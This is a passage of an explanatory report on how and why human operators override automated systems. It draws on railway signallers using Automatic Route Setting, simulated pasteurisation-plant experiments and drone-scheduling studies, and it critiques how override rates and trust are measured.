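# Human Overrides of Automated Systems: Mistrust, Over-reliance and Differences Between Operators

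## What overriding automation means and how it goes wrong

On a modern cruise ship, an automated navigation system works out the ship's position and an autopilot holds the course. The officer on watch seldom steers, but monitors both systems and takes over when something goes wrong. On the *Royal Majesty*, the navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Lee and See (2004) mention this grounding in *Trust in Automation*, a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. They also mention the opposite problem in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

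An operator is anyone who supervises an automated system and can intervene, such as a ship's officer, a railway signaller, or a judge who has a computer-generated risk score on file. An override is any act by which the operator stops, replaces, pre-empts or sets aside what the automation does or recommends, such as taking the wheel or ruling against the risk score. The override rate is the share of the automation's actions or recommendations in which the operator intervenes or, for continuous work, the share of working time during which the operator does so. These two measures can give very different figures for the same person, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

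Many organisations rely on a person to approve, watch or correct an automated system, which is called human-in-the-loop supervision. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) looked at cars, airliners and missile defence and concluded that this supervision cannot prevent every accident or error. One difficulty is that operators differ. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) wrote that large individual differences make it hard to predict whether someone will use an automated system at all.

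### Five outcomes

At any given moment the automation is right or wrong, and the operator leaves it alone or overrides it.

| | Operator leaves it alone | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation right** | Correct reliance | Needless override |
| **Automation wrong** | Missed override | Needed override |

In a fifth outcome, the operator is right to step in but does it badly. For example, a driver may take the wheel in time but swerve into another car. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed research from road, air, sea and rail and described how this happens. People who only monitor a machine can lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. They have to regain it before they can take over well, and an emergency may not give them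 enough time.

Manual skill can fade too. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a classic experiment in which people practised holding a model plane level and on target. Those who came back after one or two years did worse for roughly the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of practice, and then recovered. A driver who has to take over in an emergency has much less time than that. However, the evidence that automation itself erodes the skills of working operators is so far only correlational. The paper also cites studies in which automated driving improved situation awareness, because motivated drivers had attention to spare once the car did the steering.

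Real events are hard to sort into the table because an operator who brakes early may prevent the event that would have shown whether braking was necessary. Experiments on AI advice avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers, and some also record the person's own answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching away from a right answer after receiving wrong advice. The opposite error is keeping a wrong answer after receiving right advice. Recording the first answer distinguishes people who follow a machine from people who happen to agree with it. This method is less suited to driving, because a driver forms no separate answer about each small turn of the wheel.

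### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard names for the two bad habits, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, or depending on automation more than its performance warrants. It leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and tends to produce missed overrides. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. It tends to produce needless overrides, or operators who never switch the system on. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

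The match is loose, because misuse and disuse describe how a person uses a machine over time, while the cells of the table describe single events. A careful operator who trusts a good system exactly as much as it deserves will still occasionally miss a failure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which applies the 1997 distinction to current AI, treats over-reliance as typically unintentional.

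Disuse often starts with mistrust, which means trusting automation less than its performance warrants. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can produce more false alarms than true ones. For example, if an alarm catches every fault and sounds wrongly in only 1 per cent of fault-free hours, and a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, the operator hears about ten false alarms for each true one and may well learn to ignore them all. Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm's threshold, but de Winter and colleagues note that the warning may then come too late to act on. Other disuse has little to do with false alarms. Some drivers leave lane-keeping assistance off because, they say, they can stay in the lane without it.

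*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment for the US Army that measured both errors. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid gave its answer first. The aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants' probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong, the researchers' measure of misuse, and 0.13 when it was right, their measure of disuse.

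People were therefore more likely to make a mistake when the aid was wrong than when it was right, but the number of mistakes caused by misuse also depends on how often the aid was wrong. The two figures come from a signal-detection analysis, but they can be treated roughly as error rates. Over 200 pictures, the 90 per cent aid would give 20 wrong verdicts, leading to about 5 errors, and 180 right ones, leading to about 23. The 60 per cent aid would give 80 wrong verdicts, leading to about 22 errors, and 120 right ones, leading to about 16. The more accurate the aid, the larger the share of the remaining errors that comes from people going against it when it was right.

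In related studies, participants saw the aid's answers only after giving their own. They then chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the switch from misuse to disuse to the order of events. That may be right, but the measure also changed, from an answer about each picture to a single bet on who was better, so order can't be the whole explanation.

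It is unsettled whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common overall. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which under-reliance appeared more often across human-AI systems, though much depended on context. It also cites a medical imaging study in which physicians abandoned correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion.

### Automation bias, complacency and calibrated trust

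Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the automation raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as when a driver follows satellite navigation down a closed road. Both are missed overrides, though the second can look like vigorous action to an observer.

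Complacency is mainly a failure of monitoring rather than decision-making. The operator isn't suspicious enough of the automation and stops checking it. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had grown so comfortable testing the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Complacency and automation bias often go together. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which the operators who more often followed bad advice were also less likely to check the raw sensor data. Reliable automation makes complacency worse, since a long run without failures gives people no reason to check.

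Researchers usually propose calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the person's actual use of the automation. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because an operator may trust a system and still have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

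In their account, trust needs resolution and specificity as well as a sound average level. Trust has resolution when a large change in what the machine can do brings a correspondingly large change in trust. It has specificity when it varies by function or condition, rather than being one opinion of the whole machine. For example, a driver may rely on the car to keep its distance but not to read a temporary road sign, or rely on it in sunshine but not in heavy rain.

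Asking operators how much they trust a machine is a poor substitute for watching how they use it, because reported trust predicts behaviour inconsistently. Papadimitriou and colleagues include a driving-simulator experiment with 69 people in which those who trusted the automation more took longer to recover manual control in an emergency. In a ship simulator, however, deck-officer cadets' trust did not correlate with how fast they noticed a failed autopilot, and the cadet who noticed fastest trusted it most.

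### Why the override rate does not show who is safer

The override rate combines two aspects of operator behavior, discrimination and the intervention threshold. Discrimination is how well an operator tells the automation's wrong actions from its right ones. The intervention threshold is how strong the signs of trouble must be before the operator steps in. Better discrimination means more needed overrides for the same number of needless ones, while a lower threshold means more of both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to first tell correct advice from incorrect and then act on the difference.

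Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and two operators each override 50. The first catches 9 of the wrong actions and makes 41 needless overrides. The second catches 1 and makes 49 needless overrides. Someone who overrode 50 actions at random would catch at least one of the wrong ones about 40 per cent of the time, so the second operator is adding very little. A manager who saw only the override rate, which is 5 per cent for both, could not tell the two operators apart.

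Suppose that the first operator has a fright and lowers her threshold. She now acts on weaker signs, though she is no better at telling wrong actions from right ones. She might override 150 actions, catching all 10 wrong ones and interrupting the machine needlessly 140 times. A colleague with the same ability and a much higher threshold might override only 8, of which 6 were wrong. He intervenes far less often than the second operator and is a much better safeguard. Whether he is better than the first operator depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a needless interruption, which has to be judged separately for a railway or a court. Signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise, relates threshold and discrimination in a formula.

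Some of the usual tests for over-reliance also fail on these numbers. Under two of the tests in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a person relies too much on a machine if he accepts its suggestions more often than it is right, or if he accepts its wrong suggestions more often than its right ones. The second operator accepts 95 per cent of the actions of a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, and he accepts 95 per cent of its right actions and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. He therefore passes both tests while missing nine errors out of ten. When errors are rare, almost anyone can pass the first test, so operators should be judged by the share of wrong actions they catch.

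That share is difficult to measure because it requires a fair number of known automation errors per person, and good automation makes few. Organisations usually have override rates instead, which do show that people differ. One simulator study in Papadimitriou and colleagues' review sorted early users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, into risky, moderately risky and conservative groups. The risky drivers trusted the system more and took longer to respond to critical events. Such a pattern of monitoring and overriding is an operator style if it holds over time.

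Differences of this kind can be traced to people only if the machine stays the same, so this report uses cases in which several people faced the same automated system or closely comparable ones. Some of the systems are AI, such as driverless cars and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Others are older automation, such as the equipment that sets routes for trains or tells pilots to climb. In every case, a person supervises a system that mostly works and has to decide when to step in. The work itself may still differ, since two signallers may work the same desk at different hours and one judge may get harder cases than another. A gap between two override rates can therefore reflect the work as well as the person.

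## Railway signallers and automatic route setting in Britain

Before a train can pass through a junction, a signaller or computer must set its route by moving the points (the short movable rails that steer it from one track to another) and clearing the signals ahead. In Britain's oldest signal boxes, signallers do this by pulling levers. In the large modern centres, a computer system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets most routes, while the signaller watches on screens and steps in when the computer seems likely to make a mistake.

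Nora Balfe, a human-factors researcher, spent three years working inside Network Rail, the company that owns and runs the tracks, to study how signallers work with automatic route setting (ARS). Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, explains that ARS came into use around 1989. It downloads the timetable every day and sets a route ahead of each train that enters its area. It also looks for conflicts, where two trains need the same piece of track or their paths cross. If both trains are ready to go at the same time, ARS considers their priority, how late they are and where the timetable sends them next, then sets the route for the train that it calculates will cause the least delay.

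ARS makes each decision at the moment it acts, so it can't show signallers its next move in advance. They learn of the decision when the route appears on the screen. Signallers can type in a query about a particular train, and ARS may reply that the train is waiting for another one, but this answer can be out of date within seconds. One signaller told Balfe that he had received this reply about a freight train and then watched ARS set the train's route half a minute later.

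The interlocking, a safety system separate from ARS, stops both ARS and signallers from setting a route that conflicts with one already set. A bad decision by ARS therefore normally causes delay or sends a train the wrong way, rather than putting two trains on a collision course. The signallers Balfe interviewed trusted the interlocking completely, but trusted ARS only up to a point.

### Getting in first

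ARS gives no warning of what it will do, so a signaller who wants a different outcome has to act first. The simplest way is to set the route by hand early. A signaller can also take a single train out of ARS and route it manually, or switch ARS off for one part of the area. Signallers rarely switch off the whole system, and mostly do so in extreme disruption.

The most popular method is to place a computerised reminder on a signal, which stops ARS from setting the route. Reminders are meant to keep signallers from sending a train towards a blocked line or people working on the track, and in older signal boxes they were physical caps put over a lever or button. Signallers found that they could also use the computerised version to hold one train back, then lift it once another had gone first. This takes a click or two, but they have to be quick. One signaller, filmed at work, was still placing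 his reminders when ARS set the route he meant to block.

Balfe thought this habit could be dangerous because a signaller who lifts reminders all day to let trains through may one day lift one that is protecting track workers. Only one of the signallers she interviewed worried about this, although the two signalling experts she consulted also said that reminders were not meant for steering ARS. She suggested giving signallers a separate tool for that, with a different name and appearance.

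When Balfe asked signallers why they had stepped in, they commonly mentioned late trains, trains in the wrong order and trains coming out of a depot. Some said they set routes by hand because they did not trust ARS to do it. Others were doing jobs that ARS cannot do, such as letting two trains share a platform. These last interventions are not really overrides, because there was no automated decision to replace.

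### Ninety minutes at the desk

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 working signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS. Most research on trust in automation has instead tested novices on a simulated system that they could only turn on or off. The researchers chose two workstations at each of four signalling centres, one with heavy traffic through station areas and one with a depot. Balfe names the centres in her thesis as York, Liverpool Street in London, Ashford and Tyneside. The researchers matched the workstations as closely as they could, using a checklist to score features such as the number of signals and level crossings and the speed of trains.

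The researchers observed three sessions at each desk, 24 in all, always between 4.30 and 6 in the afternoon. Three signallers happened to be on duty twice. Every 5 seconds the observer noted the signaller's activity, giving 1,080 entries per session. Intervening meant pressing the button on the trackerball, a device that works like a mouse, or using the ARS keyboard. Monitoring meant only watching the screens. Quiet time covered anything unrelated to signalling, from reading a newspaper to making tea. The remaining categories were planning, communicating and, on Tyneside, watching level crossings on camera.

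| Share of the 90 minutes | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| Monitoring | 16% | 48% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 4% | 22% | 66% |

The override rate here is the share of working time spent intervening. Signallers spent between less than a minute and about 17 minutes of the session on interventions. The average use of the trackerball lasted 8 seconds, so 9 per cent of the session would be about 60 interventions. This conversion is rough because the length of interventions may vary between signallers. Signallers also used the keyboard to look things up, so a little of the time went on queries to ARS rather than overrides.

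Some of the variation in how much signallers intervened was between desks. Signallers at one Liverpool Street desk spent an average of 4 per cent of their time intervening, and those at the other spent 13 per cent. But signallers also differed when they worked the same desk at the same hour, with almost the same trains. Combined across all eight desks, the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) between sessions at the same desk was about 4 percentage points. The desk averages had a standard deviation of about 3 points, most of which could arise by chance because each average rests on three sessions. Disruption does not explain the spread either. Thirteen sessions ran without any problem, and the three with the most trouble did not have the highest levels of intervention.

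One signaller chose not to use ARS at all. Balfe reports that most signallers at his Ashford desk leave it off, so the two colleagues who used it there were unusual. In the questionnaire, he did not say that he disliked ARS. Signallers at his desk spent an average of 8 per cent of their time intervening, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so his own share can't have been much above 13 per cent. At another desk, a signaller with ARS running reached 19 per cent. A signaller who sets every route by hand on a quiet stretch of railway can therefore spend less time intervening than one who supervises ARS on a busy stretch.

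The idle spells were short, so even a signaller who was idle for 66 per cent of the session was not necessarily complacent. The longest anyone spent away from the desk was just under 3 minutes, and the longest spell at the desk without any signalling activity was 4 minutes 35 seconds. Two signallers spent much of their quiet time talking to the researcher, who tried not to start conversations but didn't want to offend people whose help she would need again.

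The observer also had to judge attention from posture. She recorded active monitoring when a signaller sat up and passive monitoring when he leaned back. Signallers often intervened straight after a passive spell, so Balfe and colleagues concluded that they were still taking in information, and suggest that leaning back is a sensible way for experts to save effort. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the signallers missed while leaning back.

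A second observer coded four of the sessions. The two observers agreed on only about two-thirds of the 5-second entries in three of them, and on 80 per cent in the fourth, after the second observer had gained more practice. Observers could have confused watching with idling, but they are unlikely to have recorded a signaller who hardly touched the trackerball as using it constantly.

A larger gap is that the study did not measure safety or delay. The researchers also did not record what ARS would have done if the signaller had not intervened, so no one can tell which overrides were needed. The man at 19 per cent may have been intervening needlessly, or he may have been preventing delays that a colleague at 1 per cent let happen. Balfe and colleagues nevertheless describe interventions as disuse of the automation. That goes too far, because the signallers themselves rated ARS as poor when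 trains were disrupted, and some of what they did was beyond its abilities.

### Why understanding stood out

After each session the signaller filled in a questionnaire, rating 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements covered several aspects of trust, such as reliability, predictability, competence and how well the signaller understood the system. The last statement was "I trust ARS", and the answers to it averaged close to neutral.

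The researchers then compared the three sessions at each desk and labelled the signallers high, medium or low for intervention. Comparing within desks stopped a busy desk from making everyone there look like a heavy intervener. They left out two sessions with significant disruption and one session for each of the three men they had seen twice. Of the remaining 19 signallers, eight were low interveners and five were high. They compared the answers of these two groups, and did the same for monitoring and quiet time.

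Low and high interveners differed in their answers to seven statements. Low interveners agreed more that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also agreed more that they could rely on it to function properly, that it would cope with situations they had no reason to expect it to handle, and that it gives explicit information on its intended actions. They were more inclined to say they trusted it and less inclined to call it unpredictable. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. The amount of monitoring was unrelated to any of the answers, although the researchers had expected people who distrusted ARS to watch it more closely.

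None of the three statements about competence separated the groups. This was surprising because laboratory studies had found that perceived competence was the strongest influence on trust. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust may work differently in a real safety-critical system, since the system must already be dependable and its operators have been thoroughly trained. Balfe adds in her thesis that signallers may all consider ARS about equally competent and differ mainly in how well they understand and predict it.

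Her figures only partly support that explanation. Signallers agreed closely that ARS performs well when trains run normally (an average of 4.57 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.51), so that statement does little to distinguish between them. But their answers to the other two competence statements, about disrupted running and whether ARS is as good as a signaller, varied about as much (standard deviations of 1.02 and 1.10) as their answers to the three statements about understanding (1.00 to 1.09).

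A simpler explanation is that the groups were small. With eight people in one group and five in the other, two averages have to differ by about one and a quarter standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. On these statements that is more than a full point on a five-point scale, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in perceived competence. They also never tested whether understanding mattered more than competence. They found a significant difference for understanding but not for competence, which can happen even when the two effects are nearly the same size.

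Testing 19 statements against three activities gives 57 comparisons. If trust were unrelated to behaviour, about three of these would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Nine were significant, though one of them, on whether ARS is easy to understand, was almost exactly at the threshold. None of the nine would remain significant under the strictest common correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

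That correction is strict, and it is hard to dismiss as luck that seven of the 19 tests for intervention passed, all in the expected direction. But the seven results are not independent, because a signaller who is fed up with ARS will tend to mark it down on many statements at once. For example, ARS gives almost no information about what it intends to do, so the signallers who agreed with the statement about explicit information were showing goodwill towards the system more than knowledge of it. The study gives fair support to the idea that signallers who intervene more think less well of ARS, but much weaker support to the idea that understanding makes the difference.

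No one checked how well the signallers actually understood ARS, either. The average answer to "I understand how ARS works" was 4.10 out of 5, yet six of the 21 denied that it always makes the same decision in the same circumstances. Balfe points out that it must, because it follows fixed rules. The six may have been judging circumstances by different features from those ARS uses.

The influence could also run the other way, with heavy intervention keeping understanding low. A signaller who always sets the route first never sees what ARS would have done, and so has little chance to learn how it behaves. Balfe similarly wrote that signallers who doubt ARS will take a train out of its control, and therefore rarely test what it can do. An experiment could tell the two explanations apart by teaching some signallers how ARS resolves conflicts and seeing whether they then intervened less.

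### The same system in a simulator

The observations do not show whether different habits lead to different results. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) reports an experiment that measured the performance of six experienced signallers from a large London signal box. Each ran the same half-hour of traffic three times on a training simulator, once with ARS, once with auto-routes and once setting every route by hand. Auto-routes are a simpler system that sends every train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. Halfway through each run the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the simulator scored the whole run against the timetable.

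| | ARS | Auto-routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Standard deviation between signallers | 2 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| Average workload (scale of 1 to 9) | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Signallers performed better with either kind of automation than with manual working, and they reported the least effort with ARS. The difference in score between ARS and auto-routes was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. ARS reduced workload less during the disruption, when signallers most needed help. After the platform closed, average workload with ARS roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.7, because signallers who had been mostly watching had to steer trains around the blockage, but it stayed below the workload in the other two runs.

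The six signallers' scores varied less with ARS than in either of the other runs, even though the signallers differed more in how they monitored. The standard deviation of the time they spent leaning back to monitor was 273 seconds with ARS and 43 seconds when they worked by hand. Setting every route by hand leaves little time for leaning back, so signallers behave similarly. Automation gives them time to use as they choose, and here their choices did not make their scores differ much. A short test of six people cannot show that such choices never matter, especially over a full shift.

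In the simulator study, Balfe and colleagues judged the spread in trackerball use to be fairly small and inferred that the scenario, not personal preference, drove intervention. This conflicts with their field study in signalling centres, where they attributed most of the spread to the individual. With ARS, the simulator signallers used the trackerball for 108 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 67 seconds, or about 60 per cent of the average. When they worked by hand, the standard deviation was only about 12 per cent of the average. Some of the spread with ARS may reflect the platform closure, but the simulator results do not show that signallers all intervene to the same extent.

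The experiment confirmed how much signallers use reminders to control ARS. Signallers spent about five to seven times as long on reminders with ARS running as in the other two conditions, even though the closed platform needed protection in all three. We don't know whether these extra overrides helped, because the simulator gave one score for the whole run and the researchers had no measure of how often ARS would have gone wrong after the platform closed.

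### Is it a stable style?

Three signallers appeared twice in the field study, and they provide the only direct evidence on whether these differences reflect individual operator styles.

A signaller at York behaved almost identically in both sessions, though he worked at a different desk each time. A signaller at Liverpool Street, also at two different desks, behaved differently in each session. Neither session is a good guide to how he usually works, because there was disruption during one and he spent a good deal of time talking to the researcher in the other. A signaller on Tyneside worked both times at the desk that controls the Darlington area. Everything ran smoothly on one day, and on the other there was at most a minor problem with little or no effect. His behaviour still differed a great deal, above all in how much he intervened, and Balfe and colleagues could not explain why.

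The same man worked two of the three Darlington sessions, and these are the only pair in which the desk, the hour and the conditions were all roughly the same. That makes them the fairest test of whether a signaller has a stable style, and the result was evidence against it. Two afternoons can't settle the question, but they weaken the claim that differences at the same desk come down to the individual. Darlington also had one of the two widest spreads in intervention of all the desks, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so part of what looks like a difference between people is a difference between one person's days.

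The same problem affects the questionnaire results. The Darlington signaller answered the questions once, and the researchers assigned him to a group using only one of his two sessions, though the other might have put him in a different group. There were five high interveners, so moving one man could change which statements pass the test.

Local custom may explain some of the remaining differences between signallers. Most signallers at one Ashford desk leave ARS off, which looks more like a shared habit than a series of individual decisions. At York, every signaller the researchers watched crossed trains off a printed timetable as they passed, though no rule required it, and nobody did so at the other three centres. New signallers may well pick up their colleagues' habits, including how readily they override ARS. If so, moving a signaller to another centre could change his override rate even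 if his character stayed the same.

Researchers could test whether signallers have a stable style by following the same people at the same desk over many shifts and logging what ARS would have done each time a signaller acted before it. This would show how much of the variation comes from differences between signallers, and which overrides were worth making. No later study appears to have done this on a railway, or to have repeated the questionnaire comparison with a larger group. The observations in the 2018 paper date from 2010 or earlier, since Balfe reported the same 24 sessions in her thesis that year.

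## Laboratory operators of a simulated plant and a group of drones

In a laboratory, researchers can give every operator the same machine, make it fail at a chosen moment and watch who takes over. At a real signalling centre, they cannot replay an afternoon to see what the computer would have done if the signaller had left it alone. Two laboratory simulations, one of a milk pasteurisation plant and one in which the operator commands several unmanned vehicles at once, help to explain why some people intervene more than others.

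### The pasteurisation plant

The simulated plant pasteurises milk. Raw milk enters a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to an output vat. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, while cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run dry. The pump can run automatically or under manual control. Switching it to manual is an override, and the override rate is the share of time that the operator keeps the pump in manual.

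*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with this plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant and followed the same procedure for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The experimenter makes the pump either deliver 10 per cent more milk than the operator requested or miss the target by a small random amount. The display can also show a false flow rate, even when the pump works perfectly. After each run, the operators answer questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a line that runs from "none at all" to "extremely high".

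Muir and Moray found a high correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it, with operators doing the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they watched it. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered their trust, including faults that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. Their trust therefore had some of the specificity that Lee and See recommend, though only at the level of components.

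*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment, published by Lee and Moray in 1992, that followed operators' trust over time. Operators controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which could be run automatically or manually, for 10 training runs and 50 experimental runs over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on runs 26 and 40. Operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every run. Their ratings rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

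Trust also depends on earlier runs. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) found that the effects of a fault were spread over several runs. Two operators at the same machine can therefore trust it differently just because only one of them was on duty when it last broke down.

### Trust against self-confidence

Which operators intervene depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. Lee and Moray concluded from the simulated plant in 1994 that people will often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task exceeds their trust in the machine's ability to do it (summarised in Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016, *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*).

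Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the automatic pump at 7 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 8 and takes over, while the other rates his at 5 and leaves the pump alone. Persuading her that the pump is reliable may achieve little, because she already trusts it as much as he does. Whether she is right to take over depends on how well she and the pump actually perform. An operator who overestimates his own skill will override the machine needlessly even if he judges its reliability perfectly.

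John Lee tested how well trust and self-confidence predict operators' use of automatic control. His statistical model also included each operator's individual bias towards automatic or manual control, which the two ratings did not explain. Together, trust, self-confidence and this bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers.

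That is a close fit, but it doesn't show how much trust and self-confidence contributed by themselves, because a model that follows the same people from run to run will also do well if they seldom change their habits. In a further experiment, the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. They are the best evidence from the simulated plant for an operator style, though a laboratory experiment can't show whether such a bias lasts for years.

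How people compare the machine's ability with their own also affects how they learn from its mistakes. Yang and colleagues showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then tested them 40 times on which of two pictures they had seen. In each test, participants chose on their own, saw a computer's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust. The computer was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

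Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. A success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture, and a failure lowered it slightly more when the participant had first chosen the right one, though the effect for failures was only marginally significant. If that effect holds, two people can see a machine make the same mistakes and the more skilled one can end up trusting it less. Skill would then encourage overrides both by raising self-confidence and by lowering trust.

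People do not always switch between manual and automatic control when the better option changes. For their conference paper *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disrupted either the automatic controllers or the operators' manual control. Operators switched to manual when automatic control became impossible. When the disturbance affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

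### How a habit can sustain itself

In Jieun Lee's replication, people running the same simulated plant differed widely in how much they used its automation. Twelve male students in Japan took part, but three let the plant crash and were excluded from the analysis. Of the remaining nine, three ran the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode.

In the sessions without any fault, the pump was on automatic for an average of 64 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. If every run had been either entirely automatic or entirely manual, the standard deviation would have been about 48 points, so people hardly ever mixed the two within a run, and almost nobody was close to the average.

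Trust explained only about a tenth of the variance in time spent in automatic mode (correlation 0.31) and a little under a quarter of the variance in the number of manual adjustments (correlation −0.48). Both figures come from 324 ratings by only nine people, so they are less certain than the number of ratings suggests. Jieun Lee calls the difference in trust between the manual and automatic operators significant, but the reported p-values are above 0.4. With only three people in each group, such a difference could easily arise by chance.

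If trust differed so little, something else must have kept people in their chosen mode. One candidate is that an operator who works by hand learns nothing about the automation. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built this into a mathematical model. An operator holds a belief about how capable the automation is, and each new piece of information moves the belief part of the way towards the truth:

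new belief = old belief + *b* × (true capability − old belief)

The value of *b* is higher when the system shows more clearly how it is performing. Trust then follows belief with a delay:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × new belief + random variation

A small *s* makes trust slow to change. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own skill in the same way. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference for it rises above an upper threshold, and to manual control when that preference falls below a lower one.

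An operator's belief about the automation becomes more accurate only if the operator can see how the automation performs. Gao and Lee point out that air traffic controllers can watch how their radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but someone who sorts copies by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. In their model, an operator's belief gradually returns to its starting point when the operator has no information.

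Suppose the automation deserves a rating of 90 out of 100, and two operators each deserve 75 and know it. One starts out believing the automation deserves 80, so he uses it. If each run closes a fifth of the gap between his belief and the true rating, he reaches about 89 after ten runs. His colleague starts at 60, so he works by hand and stays at 60. Their disagreement has grown from 20 points to 29, though each choice is reasonable given what the operator believes. If the colleague could see the automation's performance while working by hand, his belief would pass 75 after four runs. This simple version leaves out the thresholds, the delay in trust and the random variation, but it shows how a small initial difference in belief can become a lasting difference in whether operators use the automation.

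Like the photocopier, the automatic pump does nothing while the operator works by hand, so the operator cannot see how well it would perform. This may be why Lee and Moray's operators did not hand control back when manual control failed. They may also have assumed that whatever was disturbing manual control would disturb the automatic controller too. A signaller who always sets the route before the computer does is similarly unable to see what the computer would have done.

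### People who trust machines in general

The model needs a starting belief, which differs from person to person. Yang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Merritt and Ilgen as evidence that a general tendency to trust automation influences how much people trust a particular system after using it. Researchers also credit Merritt and Ilgen with finding that the people most disposed to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed.

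If so, an operator who rarely intervenes could become one of the quickest to intervene after the automation fails, and an override rate measured before a failure would be a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. Part of such a result may come from the scale itself, since a person who starts at 90 out of 100 can lose more points than one who starts at 40. To show that trusting people overreact, an experiment would need to find that they end up with less trust than the others, or at least lose a larger share of what they had.

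People who tend to trust machines may also tend to trust other people. Pearson et al. (2016) asked participants to find the safest route for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Participants with higher dispositional trust trusted both the person and the tool more. Such people might be slow to override a machine and equally slow to reject a colleague's advice to switch it off.

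Attitudes may also matter less as people gain experience. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both advisors. Among those who took advice, people who liked the automation better than the person came to rely on it more in the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance. A questionnaire given to new operators might therefore predict their reliance on automation better in the first week than over the first year.

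### A planner that asks for attention

In the drone experiments, operators choose when to act rather than whether to use the machine. One operator commands several unmanned vehicles of different kinds that search an area, track targets and destroy hostile ones. The operator identifies targets, answers messages and approves every weapon launch, while an automated planner schedules the vehicles' tasks. The vehicles keep following the last approved plan and can swap tasks among themselves without the operator's approval.

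To replan, the operator presses a button and compares the planner's latest suggestion with the current plan, then accepts, rejects or tries to change the suggestion. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, prompted operators to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The button turned green and a sound played if the planner had found a plan that was better by its own calculation. Operators could ignore the prompt, and could also replan at any other time.

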